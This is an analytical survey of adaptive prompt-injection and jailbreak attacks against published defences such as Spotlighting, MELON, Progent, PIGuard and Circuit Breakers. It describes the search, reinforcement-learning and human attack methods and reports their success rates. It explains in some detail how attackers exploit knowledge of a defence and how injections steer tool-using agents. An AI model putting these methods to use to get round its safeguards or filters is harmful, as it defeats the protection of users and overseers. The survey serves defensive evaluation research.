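- **Prompting.** These defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks untrusted material so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO (robust prompt optimisation) appends text that a program has optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers changes the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts on a harmful answer. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for data.
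- **Filtering.** A separate classifier looks for attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product.
- **Secret knowledge.** These defences run a hidden check. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request.

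RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, so Nasr and colleagues tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They tested eight of the other ten defences on AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant that can use tools such as email and a calendar. Each scenario pairs a task from the user with an injected task from an attacker. They used 80 scenarios and left out the banking ones, which they considered less realistic.

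### Attackers that propose, score, select and update

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each by how the defended system responds.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

They filled in this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human contestants.

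Gradient-based attacks work less well on text than on images, because an attacker can't change text in arbitrarily small steps. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers. The gradient may point towards a better list, but that list almost never matches an actual token, so the attacker has to substitute a real one and can lose the improvement. These attacks also need at least partial access to the model's internals, which the makers of commercial models withhold. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack only against RPO, running the standard algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), as originally published.

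In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes the candidates. Each session has five rounds. In each round, the model sends a candidate to the defended system and receives the response and a score, which it can use in the next round. Each test case gets 32 sessions, or 160 candidates, and the attack uses the best score from each session to update the model's weights. The model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

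People still had to design the score for each defence. It was usually based partly on the probability the defended model assigned to the attacker's desired output. For Data Sentinel, it also used the probability the detector assigned to its own secret key. A real attacker wouldn't know that key, but could run a private copy of the detector with a key of their own. The attack on Data Sentinel made almost no progress at first, then improved rapidly after a few partial successes.

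The search attack needs no training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and the defended system runs them. Another model scores the result of each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure could not guide the search before its first success. The program keeps a varied pool of good attempts and gives some of them to Gemini in the next round. Against filters, it also gives Gemini the filter's confidence score. Each scenario is limited to 800 queries, although the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

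Nasr and colleagues edited the search's general instructions by hand but didn't tune its numerical settings for any defence. The attack then adapted through the feedback it received. This adaptation was looser than in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues wrote a new loss function for almost every defence.

Researchers testing image classifiers can start from PGD or AutoAttack, but text has no equally reliable standard attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore used their judgement to choose a method for each defence. They mostly chose by benchmark, using search and human attackers on AgentDojo and reinforcement learning elsewhere. No defence faced all four methods, so a low attack success rate may reflect the choice of method rather than the strength of the defence.

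### Results for the twelve

Most of the figures below come from the software developer Simon Willison's transcription, in *Prompt injection* (2025), of the paper's chart of static and automated attacks. The defences tested on AgentDojo use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For three defences, the table also gives the designers' own figure.

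| Defence | Static or weak attack | Automated attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% (designers: about 1%) | 99% | Search |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | 0% | 99% | Reinforcement learning and gradient |
| Circuit Breakers | 8% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | 62% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% (designers: 2%) | 96% | Search |
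| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | 0% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | 0% | 80% | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | 0% (designers: 0.24–1.27%) | 89% | Search |

The chart shows 0% for Model Armor under the static attack, but the paper's appendix lists 28% for the same model. Unlike the other figures, the 80% for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task. The attacker tried to make a model that was sorting texts by sentiment sort them into spam and normal messages instead, or to make a spam-sorting model sort by sentiment. An undefended model does about equally well at the attacker's task, so the defence offered no visible protection.

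Nasr and colleagues caution against using the results to rank the defences, because the benchmarks, methods and underlying models differ. The underlying model alone can change the results. The next table compares the search attack's results on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Median queries cover only the scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The last column shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

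| Defence | Success, Gemini | Median queries, Gemini | Success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
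| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |

On Gemini, the attacker needed a median of one more query when Spotlighting was used. Spotlighting seems to have helped more on GPT-5 Mini, lowering the success rate from 75% to 47%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a bigger budget would break this model too. PIGuard reduced the success rate on every model, by 26 to 39 points. It also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, and a filter that blocks so much harmless material will stop some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining protection would survive if the filters were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

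The static attack failed in every scenario on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A designer who tested any of these defences on that model with that attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence. The search broke the undefended model in three of four scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted material. An injection can't change a fixed plan, so the attack would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. These designs suit a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. The twelve results are strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist bad instructions, but they don't cover systems that restrict what the agent can do.

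### MELON and the value of knowing the defence

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against MELON both with and without information about the defence, which gives a rare measurement of how much that information helps the attacker.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, began from the observation that an agent under an attacker's control pays little attention to what the user asked for. Their defence tests for this before the agent carries out each action:

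1. Run the model again on everything its tools have returned so far, but replace the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request for a summary.
2. Record any actions the model proposes in this second run, such as sending an email. Keep those from earlier steps too, because in the real run the agent may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's.
3. Compare the action proposed in the real run with the recorded ones. If any pair is similar enough, stop the agent.

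Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 AgentDojo cases with four fixed attacks. MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% on GPT-4o, and from 28.50% to 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B. They also examined 66 successful attacks. In most of these, the attacker wanted the agent to write something to the user, such as a recommendation to buy an expensive product, so there was no action to compare. In the others, the two runs happened to differ, for example because the agent invented information instead of looking it up.

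They added a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses $n$ different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. Let $\theta$ be the alarm threshold and $\mu$ the expected similarity between the two runs during a real attack. If $\mu>\theta$, then

$$P(\text{attack missed})\leq e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}$$

With 100 requests, $\mu=0.7$ and $\theta=0.5$, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. But the formula assumes that the checks err independently and that $\mu$ stays above the threshold. An attacker who can make the two runs behave differently pushes $\mu$ below $\theta$, and the guarantee no longer applies. Fixed attacks were written without MELON in mind, so they were not designed to do this.

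These are the results that Nasr and colleagues obtained on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Static attack on MELON | 23% |
| Search on MELON, without information about it | 76% |
| Search on MELON, with full knowledge of its paper and code | 95% |
| Search on the undefended model | 100% |

Without information about the defence, the search found, by chance, injections that led to a harmful action only in the real run. Once it had the details of the defence, it quickly found how to make an injection's effect depend on which run processed it. This raised the attack's success rate across the 80 scenarios from 76% to 95%, reducing the number of failed attacks from about 19 to four.

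Knowing the defence thus added 19 points, while moving from a static attack to a search without that knowledge added 53. The search received feedback from the defended system and had up to 800 tries, and the experiment can't separate their contributions to the larger gain. Even so, a designer who keeps a defence secret but lets an attacker query it freely loses most of the protection.

Knowing how MELON works raised the attack success rate by 19 points, from 76% to 95%, but this gain may not carry over to other defences. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run, so this knowledge should help more against MELON than against prompt sandwiching, where there is little to discover. The search results also vary considerably from one attempt to the next, and the figure comes from a single model. Since designers must assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, 95% is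 the figure to report for MELON on this model, and 76% is an underestimate.

In the workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the source code of MELON, Data Sentinel and a third defence, DRIFT. They extracted hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks based on what they found. Success rates rose by up to 50–60%, the largest gain across several tests. This gain reflects both what the assistants learned from the code and their skill at writing attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 points.

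### A contest with more than 500 participants

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with 40 challenges, ten models and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed a text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read the text, and learned whether the attack had worked. Each defended challenge had an otherwise identical version without the defence. Participants didn't know which model they faced or that a defence might be present.

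The paper's overview lists human attacks for all eight defences tested on AgentDojo. Its appendix on the contest describes five of these defences: Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Protect AI, PromptGuard and MELON. Meta-SecAlign was among the underlying models, but there are no separate contest results for PIGuard or Model Armor.

Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge. The share of submissions that succeeded was usually small, but it is a poor measure of a defence's strength. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it, and the share also rose on four of the other five models. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it can't make a model easier to attack, and the increase probably came from differences in what people submitted. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus one point per token, so anyone who had found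 a text that worked had a reason to submit shorter versions, each of which could count as another success.

With MELON, by contrast, the share of attacks that succeeded fell on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON hindered human attackers who didn't know about it, but they still produced 69 successful injections. A few entries in the appendix show 0.0%, including MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning. The attackers can have beaten every challenge only if rounding hid a few successes, or if beating one model was enough to beat a challenge.

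### People and the search attack on the same scenarios

Human attackers and the search attack were both tested on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model. The human attackers together broke all 29, while the search attack broke 20 (69%). Nasr and colleagues conclude that human experts remain a valuable complement to automated attacks.

The comparison favours the participants, because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is

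$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. In the contest, up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search had one run without restarts. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably.

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, or about 22 scenarios, two more than the search. The search beat the other two people. This suggests that the search performs roughly as well as a committed contestant, and that the gap between the crowd's 100% and the search's 69% mostly reflects the size of the crowd. But three people are a small sample, and they probably didn't spread their effort evenly, since they could choose where to spend their time.

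The search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, while the participants didn't even know that a filter existed. But the participants could watch the agent's reasoning and appeal to human judges when the automatic grading went wrong. As a group, they needed fewer queries than the search, though a person may think for a long time before submitting a text. Nasr and colleagues warn that a person and a program use very different amounts of resources per attempt, but they don't convert the two into a common unit such as money or hours.

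Whether or not the contest was fair, contestants submitted working attacks on nine of the 29 scenarios where the search had found none. A designer who relied on the search alone would have recorded those nine as safe. The search may also have missed attacks elsewhere in the full set of 80 scenarios, so the true attack success rates for PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini could be well above those in the tables.

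### Responses from designers

In a later version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) list the search attack by Nasr and colleagues among those to which their model remains vulnerable, and they state that prompt injection is not solved. They had run their own adaptive attack on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, using the gradient attack GCG, and it succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for static attacks. This was a clear warning, but the rate was well below the 96% that the search reached on AgentDojo. Because the benchmarks differ, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the weakness of gradient attacks on text.

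Three weeks after the retest, Meta, which makes PromptGuard, published *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It doesn't mention the retest, but it calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. It advises developers to give an agent that runs without human supervision at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Meta still recommends PromptGuard as an additional layer. Willison endorses the rule as the best practical advice available, but doesn't share the hope of Nasr and colleagues that better testing will soon lead to reliable defences.

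*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on a small model. It again found low success rates under static attacks and much higher ones, up to 50.0%, under adaptive attacks for PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an automated attacker with a budget of 25 queries broke only six of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios used in 2025. The 2025 search had broken half of them within 13 queries on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates on these scenarios are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the query budget.

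## Prompt-injection defences under fixed, hand-written and optimised attacks

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the 2025 results, comes with a fixed, hand-written attack. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called fixed attacks unsatisfactory for measuring robustness and designed the benchmark so that others could add stronger ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most designers have still tested their defences on the supplied attack, and replaces that attack with an automated search.

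### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools and stored data, such as an inbox or a list of payments. A test case works like this:

1. The benchmark pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as sending money to the attacker's account.
2. It places the injection somewhere an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.
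3. The agent works on the user's task, calling tools that read and change the stored data.
4. One short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's.

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs as judges instead of a language model because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's task as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent can do it at all. AgentDojo's first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of user and attacker tasks.

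The supplied attack is a short message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It clearly beat three other wordings on GPT-4o, and choosing the best of the four for each pair raised the success rate by another 10 points. The message succeeded 45.8% of the time without names and 47.7% when it correctly named the user and the model, but only about 23% when it got either name wrong. An evaluator who reuses the message on another model without changing the model's name could therefore halve its success rate.

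### AutoDojo's search

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. They used AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites, which contain 389 pairs of user and injection tasks, and also tested two of the models on three suites from a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. They left out AgentDojo's workspace suite because agents completed neither task in 52.9% of its cases, which would have left little feedback to guide the search.

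AutoDojo's attacker can plant text in the agent's data and see how often it works. The attacker doesn't know which defence is present or what the user has asked for, and can't see the agent's reasoning. For each attacker's task and each place to plant it, the search runs as follows:

1. Test several existing attacks, including AgentDojo's own, and rank them by number of successes.
2. Show the top five to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ask why each worked or failed and what kind of defence might be present.
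3. Have the same model write one new injection, usually by revising or combining earlier ones.
4. Run the defended agent on the user tasks that lead it to read the planted text, and count the successes.
5. Add the result to the ranking and return to step 2. After six rounds, keep the best new injection.

If $C$ is the set of user tasks in step 4, the score of an injection $x$ is

$$S_C(x)=\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's task in case } c]$$

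An injection that works for four of ten users scores 4. This count gives the search more information than a single yes-or-no result, which can't distinguish an injection that works reliably from one that worked by chance.

The search tries only six injections on each pair in addition to the starting attacks, while the search by Nasr and colleagues could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

Ma and colleagues don't let the search return any of its starting attacks, because they want to measure what the new text adds. AutoDojo can therefore score lower than the fixed attack. When it does, the fixed attack's score is the better estimate of a defence's weakness.

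### Results by type of defence

These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
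| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Testing with only the fixed attack overstated the robustness of filters the most. PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter looked strong against it, but AutoDojo at least doubled the success rate against each. AutoDojo's injections could pass as ordinary data, with no sentence that read like an order. The two prompting defences and PromptGuard gave little protection against either attack, so the fixed attack was enough to show that they were weak.

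Defences that limit the agent's actions resisted attacks best. CaMeL and ROPE check where the values in a tool call came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker much. DRIFT also uses a language model to check the text for conflicting instructions, and AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against it. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by more than half. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so ROPE's good result needs an independent test.

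AutoDojo's attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. Against PIGuard, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified the whole task and 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. But the second figure comes from only four user tasks, and one of the AgentDyn suites didn't show this pattern.

Some models resist both attacks without any defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time and AutoDojo 1.8%, so a defence could lower either rate only slightly.

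An adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one. Ma and colleagues tested four other automated attackers on undefended GPT-4o-mini, with the same budget as AutoDojo. The best of them succeeded 23.1% of the time, far less often than the fixed message.

### PIGuard at 0%, 28% and 71%

PIGuard's measured attack success rate on AgentDojo ranges from 0% to the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025. The two studies differ in more than the attack:

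| Attack | Model | No defence | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% |
| AutoDojo | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% |
| AutoDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 71% |
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 49% |

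**Model.** Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the attack. They use the same model, tasks and filter, and the better attack adds 28 points. Changing only the model lowers AutoDojo's figure by almost as much, from 28.0% to 0.8%, so differences between models probably explain some of the gap between 28% and 71%. Without a defence, AutoDojo succeeded against GPT-4o-mini about half the time, while the 2025 search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro every time.

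**Tasks.** Nasr and colleagues left out the banking tasks, while Ma and colleagues left out the workspace tasks. Banking supplied about 81 of AutoDojo's 109 successes against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo's success rate on the Slack and travel tasks alone was about 11%, so the choice of tasks makes the two studies' results look closer than they are.

**Knowledge and feedback.** Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the reason each injection had failed and its PIGuard score, which the 2025 search had also received. AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model had begun writing text that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. But telling the search which user tasks had succeeded, instead of just how many, raised the rate on travel from 8.6% to 15.7%. Ma and colleagues also say the 2025 results relied on human red-teamers, but the 71% came from the automated search.

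AutoDojo's attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. These gains are small, but twelve rounds is still far below the 2025 search's budget. In the scenarios where the 2025 search beat PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 46 queries, so after 46 queries it had broken only about 35% of all scenarios, half its eventual total. The 2025 search could also tailor each injection to one scenario, while AutoDojo needed text that worked for several users.

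Budget and tailoring are the most likely explanations for any part of the gap that the models don't explain. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so we don't know how much each contributes to the 43-point gap.

### Progent and the attacks that failed to adapt

Adapting the attack to Progent has made little difference so far. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then blocks any call the rules don't allow. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose new rules. An SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether a proposal would allow anything new. If it would, someone has to approve it.

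An injection therefore has to make the agent attempt a harmful call and get that call past the rules. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. This removed the guarantee that permissions can't grow without review, so Progent depended on its language model not being fooled. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this dependence. Even with automatic approval, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. Shi and colleagues excluded two of the attacker's tasks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, which Progent isn't designed to prevent.

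They also tried three adaptive attacks on the rule-writing model: a conditional instruction, a request to permit the attacker's tools, and an automated search called AgentVigil. They report only a marginal increase in attack success.

AutoDojo's success rate was slightly below the fixed attack's on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, but above it on the other three models. The largest rise was on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 1.5% to 3.6%, or about eight more successes in 389 pairs. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search against a copy of Progent with a cheaper rule-writing model, then measured the result with GPT-4o writing the rules. They say a search against the real configuration might do better.

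In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) took 351 injections that had worked on an undefended Qwen3.6-35B agent and replayed each once with Progent in place. About 27 (7.7%) worked again, although nobody had adapted them to Progent.

Success rates below 10% under such different attacks are better evidence for Progent than a low rate under any one of them. But in every test the attacker's goal came from the benchmark, and a real attacker could choose a goal that the permitted tools can achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, in 17% of their task pairs, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's.

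### What one failed template can show

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the Progent test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. They wrote one adaptive template by hand, which presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already approved step to try to get the rule-writer to allow it. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three suites with every attacker task and ran everything three times.

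| Suite | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace figures can't be used to measure Progent's effect, because the agent ignored the injections even without a defence. In the other two suites, the percentages correspond to 17 successes for the fixed attack and 13 for the template, out of 336 attempts each. The three runs gave similar results, but they used the same few tasks, so they don't show how either attack would do on other tasks.

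A fall from 4.2% to 2.6% doesn't mean that Progent is stronger against an adaptive attacker. Let $p_r$ be the chance that the rules allow the harmful call, and $p_a$ the chance that the agent makes the call if they do. The attack succeeds with probability

$$p=p_r\,p_a$$

Suppose the fixed attack has $p_r=0.1$ and $p_a=0.5$, for a success rate of 5%. A template that doubles $p_r$ to 0.2 but lowers $p_a$ to 0.2 succeeds only 4% of the time, even though it does better against the defence. Narisetty and colleagues think something like this happened, because the gentler wording meant for the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. AutoDojo had the same problem when it received PIGuard's scores.

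Running the template on the undefended agent would have been one check, but it was not among the three conditions. Counting how often the rule-writer allowed the attacker's tool would have been another. Without either figure, the failure shows only that this text didn't beat Progent on this model. Taking the better attack in each suite gives an average of 4.8%.

Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The other limits they list are a weak agent, few tasks, a single family of adaptive attack and no gradient-based attack. They dropped the travel suite because the agent kept getting stuck in long loops. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

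All four authors work for LaunchSafe, whose agent-security tools use the same general approach as Progent, so the company has a commercial interest in the defence resisting attacks. A test by someone with a reason to break Progent would be more convincing, especially one that used many templates.

### Whether to seek success or variety

An evaluator with a fixed budget can keep refining the attacks that work or try many different kinds. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to do either. It uses their catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes, such as disguising who wrote the text or giving the agent a reason to comply.

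One version of AutoPI starts with AgentDojo's fixed attack and keeps rewriting it. The other tries that attack once, writes an injection for every entry in the catalogue, and then reworks the ones that fail. In both, a language model reads the record of each failed attempt and explains what went wrong before the next rewrite. Both versions had up to 529 attempts per pair on undefended Qwen3.6-35B:

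| Strategy | Pairs broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the fixed attack | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Try the whole catalogue | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Damianakis and Psounis argue that an evaluator needs variety to avoid overestimating robustness. Let $R_c$ be the share of pairs that survive the best possible attacker restricted to class $c$. If an evaluator tests only the classes in $S$, out of all classes $\mathcal{C}$, then

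$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\geq\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}R_c$$

A model may be weakest against a class of attack the evaluator never tried. In a result from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker had missed much of what that technique could do.

But the inequality assumes the best possible attacker in each class, and a broad search has less time to spend on each strategy. On this benchmark, the narrow strategy of rewriting the fixed attack was clearly better for estimating robustness. On Qwen3.6-35B, an evaluator who ran only the catalogue search would have reported that 57% of the pairs survived, while rewriting the fixed attack left 33%. Combining the catalogue search with a slightly longer run of the rewriting strategy raised the share of broken pairs only from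 68.2% to 70.6%.

Trying a variety of attacks is more useful when no working attack is known yet. AgentDojo's fixed attack was a good starting point on its own benchmark, but it broke none of the 41 scenarios on IPI Arena, a different benchmark. There, rewriting the attack broke 12 scenarios, the catalogue search broke 14, and combining both strategies in a broader comparison broke 16.

It may also matter more when the successful attacks will be used to train the next defence. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. They didn't train a defence on attacks from AutoPI, so its benefit for training is still untested.

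The count of techniques also favours AutoPI, because the same catalogue guides its search and defines the score. To reduce this bias, Damianakis and Psounis had another language model label each successful injection without being told which program wrote it. AutoPI's catalogue search covered 31 techniques against 22 for PIMiner, the next highest, but the lead shrank to 22.9 against 20.4 when they compared equal numbers of successes. On a measure of variety that didn't use the catalogue, PIMiner was level or ahead across all pairs, while AutoPI was ahead on the pairs that the fixed attack couldn't break.

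An evaluator who wants to know how often a defence fails should therefore put most of the budget into the strongest attack available, and can then search more broadly for failures that this attack misses. If the evaluator reports the techniques alongside the success rate, a designer could see whether the defence has one weakness or many.

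## How many hours human testers spend and how much they differ

Evaluators usually limit automated attacks by number of queries or computer time, but measure human attacks in hours. A published number of hours may be the time one person spent on an attack that worked, the combined time of everyone who tried, or the length of a contest. In one 2024 experiment, testers spent about 30 times as long in total as they did on the attacks that worked.

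### Half an hour per attempt

Li, Han and colleagues ran that experiment in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, alongside a larger comparison of human and automated attacks on four defended language models. Most of their testers had red-teamed at least three leading language models before release, and at least six testers attacked each defence. They could chat with the model for as many turns as they liked but couldn't see its internals.

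The testers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. Another tester could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks at HarmBench's default settings on the three defences with public weights. One of these defences, RR, is the method behind Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues retested in 2025. The fourth defence, CYGNET, is a closed model from the company Gray Swan, so the results for automated attacks on it come from its designers' own tests.

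| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | Automated attacks as a suite | Average time of a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

On the first three defences, people's success rates were 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the whole suite of automated attacks. Skill probably explains only part of this gap, because the automated attacks had to succeed in a single turn and nobody had tuned them to the defences. More than 90% of the successful human attacks took several turns. The 2025 retest broke Circuit Breakers every time, so the human success rates were not an upper limit.

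Testers succeeded least often against RR, but their successful attacks on it took less time on average than those on LAT or CYGNET. These averages exclude failed attempts, and the 30-minute limit cut off any attack that needed longer.

### Twenty minutes or eleven hours per success

For the other experiment, Li and colleagues used a model that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to break the model in 30 minutes. Li and colleagues therefore removed the time limit, let the testers choose among 43 questions, and stopped after 240 hours of combined work. The testers recovered answers to 22 of the questions (51.2%), and the six automated attacks together recovered answers to 11 (25.6%).

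A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average. Dividing all the hours by the number of questions recovered gives a very different cost:

$$\frac{240\ \text{hours}}{22\ \text{questions}}\approx 10.9\ \text{hours per question},\qquad 22\times 20.5\ \text{minutes}\approx 7.5\ \text{hours}$$

This assumes that each recovered question needed one successful submission and that the testers spent all 240 hours attacking the model. If so, the successful submissions took about 3% of the time. The testers spent the rest on failed attempts, including any on the 21 questions that nobody broke, and on learning how the model behaved. Someone planning a similar test should plan for 11 hours per success rather than 20 minutes. Testers who knew more biology might need less time.

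### Three trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published hours, prizes and results for several trials of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that uses separate classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In the trials, the forbidden topics were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or chemical weapons alone.

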